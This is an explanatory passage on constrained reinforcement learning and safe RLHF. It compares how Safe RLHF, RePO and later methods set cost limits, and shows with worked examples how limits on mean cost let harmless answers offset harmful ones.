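Sometimes the threshold exists but the agent doesn't know it. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, give the examples of a car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws and a clinical trial of a new drug. In their model, the agent sees a noisy sample of the threshold at each step and estimates the true value by averaging these samples.

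Because the threshold may change, the average covers only the most recent fixed fraction of episodes. If the fraction is a half, the agent at episode 1,000 uses episodes 501 to 1,000. The window drops old data but still grows, so the estimate keeps improving if the threshold settles.

The agent then allows for the error in its estimate. Zuo and He require a sum to be at least the threshold, whereas a cost limit is a maximum. In terms of costs, their pessimistic version subtracts a margin from the estimated limit and their optimistic version adds one. The margin halves each time the number of observations quadruples. Over T episodes, both the lost reward and the total excess over the threshold grow roughly as √T, so quadrupling the number of episodes roughly halves the average excess. In that total, episodes below the threshold can offset episodes above it.

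Like the other methods that subtract a safety margin from the threshold, the pessimistic version can't work for a cost limit of zero.

Zuo and He's approach suits limits that the agent can observe, such as those on road signs. But people decide what collision rate is acceptable, so the agent can't discover it by driving.

### Budgets that change from step to step

A designer can also turn one limit on expected cost into a budget for each step. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) start with the total threshold and, before each step, rule out any action whose lowest achievable future cost exceeds the current budget. The agent can then pursue reward among the remaining actions without a Lagrange multiplier.

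Subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs, as in the remaining-budget formula given earlier, works if both the environment and the policy are deterministic, but it can fail if either is random. Suppose a robot has a budget of 0.1, there is no discounting, and the robot can enter a corridor that is clear nine times in ten. If it enters and the corridor is blocked, a collision with a cost of 1 is unavoidable. The expected cost of entering is 0.1, so the robot may enter. If it then finds the corridor blocked, it still has a budget of 0.1 but faces a cost of 1, so no action is permitted.

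Brahmanage and Kumar's solution is to give the robot a new budget that depends on where it ends up. Write V*(s′) for the lowest achievable expected cost from the next state and Q*(s,a) for the lowest achievable expected cost after taking action a in state s. The new budget is

$$\delta'=V^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

In the example, δ and Q* are both 0.1, so the second term is zero. The robot gets a budget of 1 in the blocked corridor and 0 in the clear one, so the average is still 0.1. In general, the average of the new budgets equals what simple subtraction would leave, because Q* is the immediate cost plus γ times the average of V* over the next states.

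This keeps the limit on expected cost but doesn't cap the cost of an individual episode. But if the starting budget is zero, only actions with Q* = 0 are allowed and the budget stays at zero, so the method is equivalent to deleting every action that could lead to a violation.

Brahmanage and Kumar tested the approach on grids, standard benchmarks and recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait, where learning by trial and error would be too dangerous.

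### Safe RLHF and the average answer

The meaning of a zero threshold depends heavily on the cost function, as language-model training shows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers with a high predicted reward. Each answer counts as one action, which ends the episode.

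*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost model trained on separate judgements of harmfulness. Annotators checked answers against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations. The cost model learns to give harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score, with the boundary at zero.

Dai and colleagues initially wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most 0. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the mean cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two.

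The limit is meant to control the probability of harmful answers, but it does so only loosely because it applies to the mean of signed scores. With a limit of 0, half of the answers can have a cost of 5 if the other half have a cost of −5. With a limit of −3, one answer in five can still cost 5 if the rest cost −5. If scores can go as low as −10, almost 70% of answers can be slightly harmful, because the remaining 30% can bring the mean down to −3.

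### Counting only the harm

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The mean cost of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, even though the second answer is harmful.

RePO replaces each answer's cost C with max{C, 0}. The two costs become 0 and 5, with a mean of 2.5, so the harmless answer no longer offsets the harmful one. Since a rectified cost can't be negative, requiring its mean to be zero is a hard constraint, under which the model must, with probability 1, give no answer that the cost model scores as harmful.

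Peng and colleagues trained two small language models and compared RePO with Safe RLHF:

| Starting model | Training | Mean cost | Answers with a cost of at most 0 | Answers GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | initial fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
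| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

Safe RLHF brought the Llama model's mean cost far below zero, yet 23% of its answers still had a positive cost. RePO produced a smaller share of such answers on both models, though not zero, and didn't lower the models' helpfulness as scored by the reward model. The cost scores also make the trained models look safer than they are, because the same cost model guided their training. GPT-4 rated about 30% of RePO's answers unsafe on a largely different set of prompts.

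One reason for the remaining harm is mathematical. Like most RLHF methods, RePO penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{R-\lambda\max\{C,0\}}{\beta}\Big),$$

where R is the answer's reward and λ is the price of harm. This factor is never zero, so no finite λ removes harmful answers completely. RePO's λ can only rise, and in practice Peng and colleagues cap it.

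With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, a cost of 5 reduces an answer's odds relative to an equally rewarded harmless answer by a factor of e^50, which effectively bans it. A cost of 0.1 reduces them by a factor of only about 2.7, so answers just over the boundary can remain common.

### Where the cost model puts zero

Rectification makes the position of the boundary more important. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model can put the boundary in the wrong place. The model learns from both safety labels and comparisons, and a comparison between two harmless answers trains it to raise the score of the slightly worse one. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, and Pandit and colleagues construct a case with five answers in which a harmless one gets a positive score. In one of their examples, the cost model marked as unsafe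 a refusal that described social engineering as dangerous and unethical.

Such an error only shifts the average when the limit is on the mean, but it forbids a harmless answer when a hard constraint applies to each answer. Pandit and colleagues instead train a classifier directly on safety labels. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, and it agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time.

They also use rectification, but they apply it after averaging. Their penalty depends on max{mean cost − d, 0}, where d is the threshold. With d = 0, costs of −10 and 5 would give no penalty because their mean is negative. Their own scores can't be negative, so harmless answers can't offset harmful ones in this way, but any positive d still permits some harmful answers. They reject limits on individual answers because training would then focus on the worst violation and become brittle. This objection is weaker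 against RePO, which averages the positive costs instead of penalising only the largest.

### Later methods

Many methods still limit the mean cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses costs that can be negative and describes the limit on expected cost as a relaxation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

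Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on the mean but add a test on held-out prompts. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the trained model's mean cost and return "No Solution Found" if the bound is too high. The bound is the sample mean plus a margin based on the sample's standard deviation.

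This works reasonably well for large samples of scores that vary from answer to answer, but it would be dangerous when the cost is 0 or 1 and collisions are rare. After ten clean episodes, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so even a threshold of zero would pass the test. The paper also describes a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any bounded cost. To support a collision rate below 0.0001, that version would need about 150 million clean episodes, compared with 30,000 for the exact calculation.

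*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model would be less likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. The training constraint is weaker, because it adds up the improvements without subtracting the places where the new model is worse. Suppose half of the reference model's answers have a cost of 2 and half have a cost of 10, while half of the new model's have a cost of −8 and half have a cost of 15. The constraint counts the decrease from 2 to −8 but ignores the increase from 10 to 15.

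Putting all the weight on the highest-cost half would remove that credit. The researchers suggest choosing the weights to suit the use, tolerating almost no harm in medicine and more in a general assistant.
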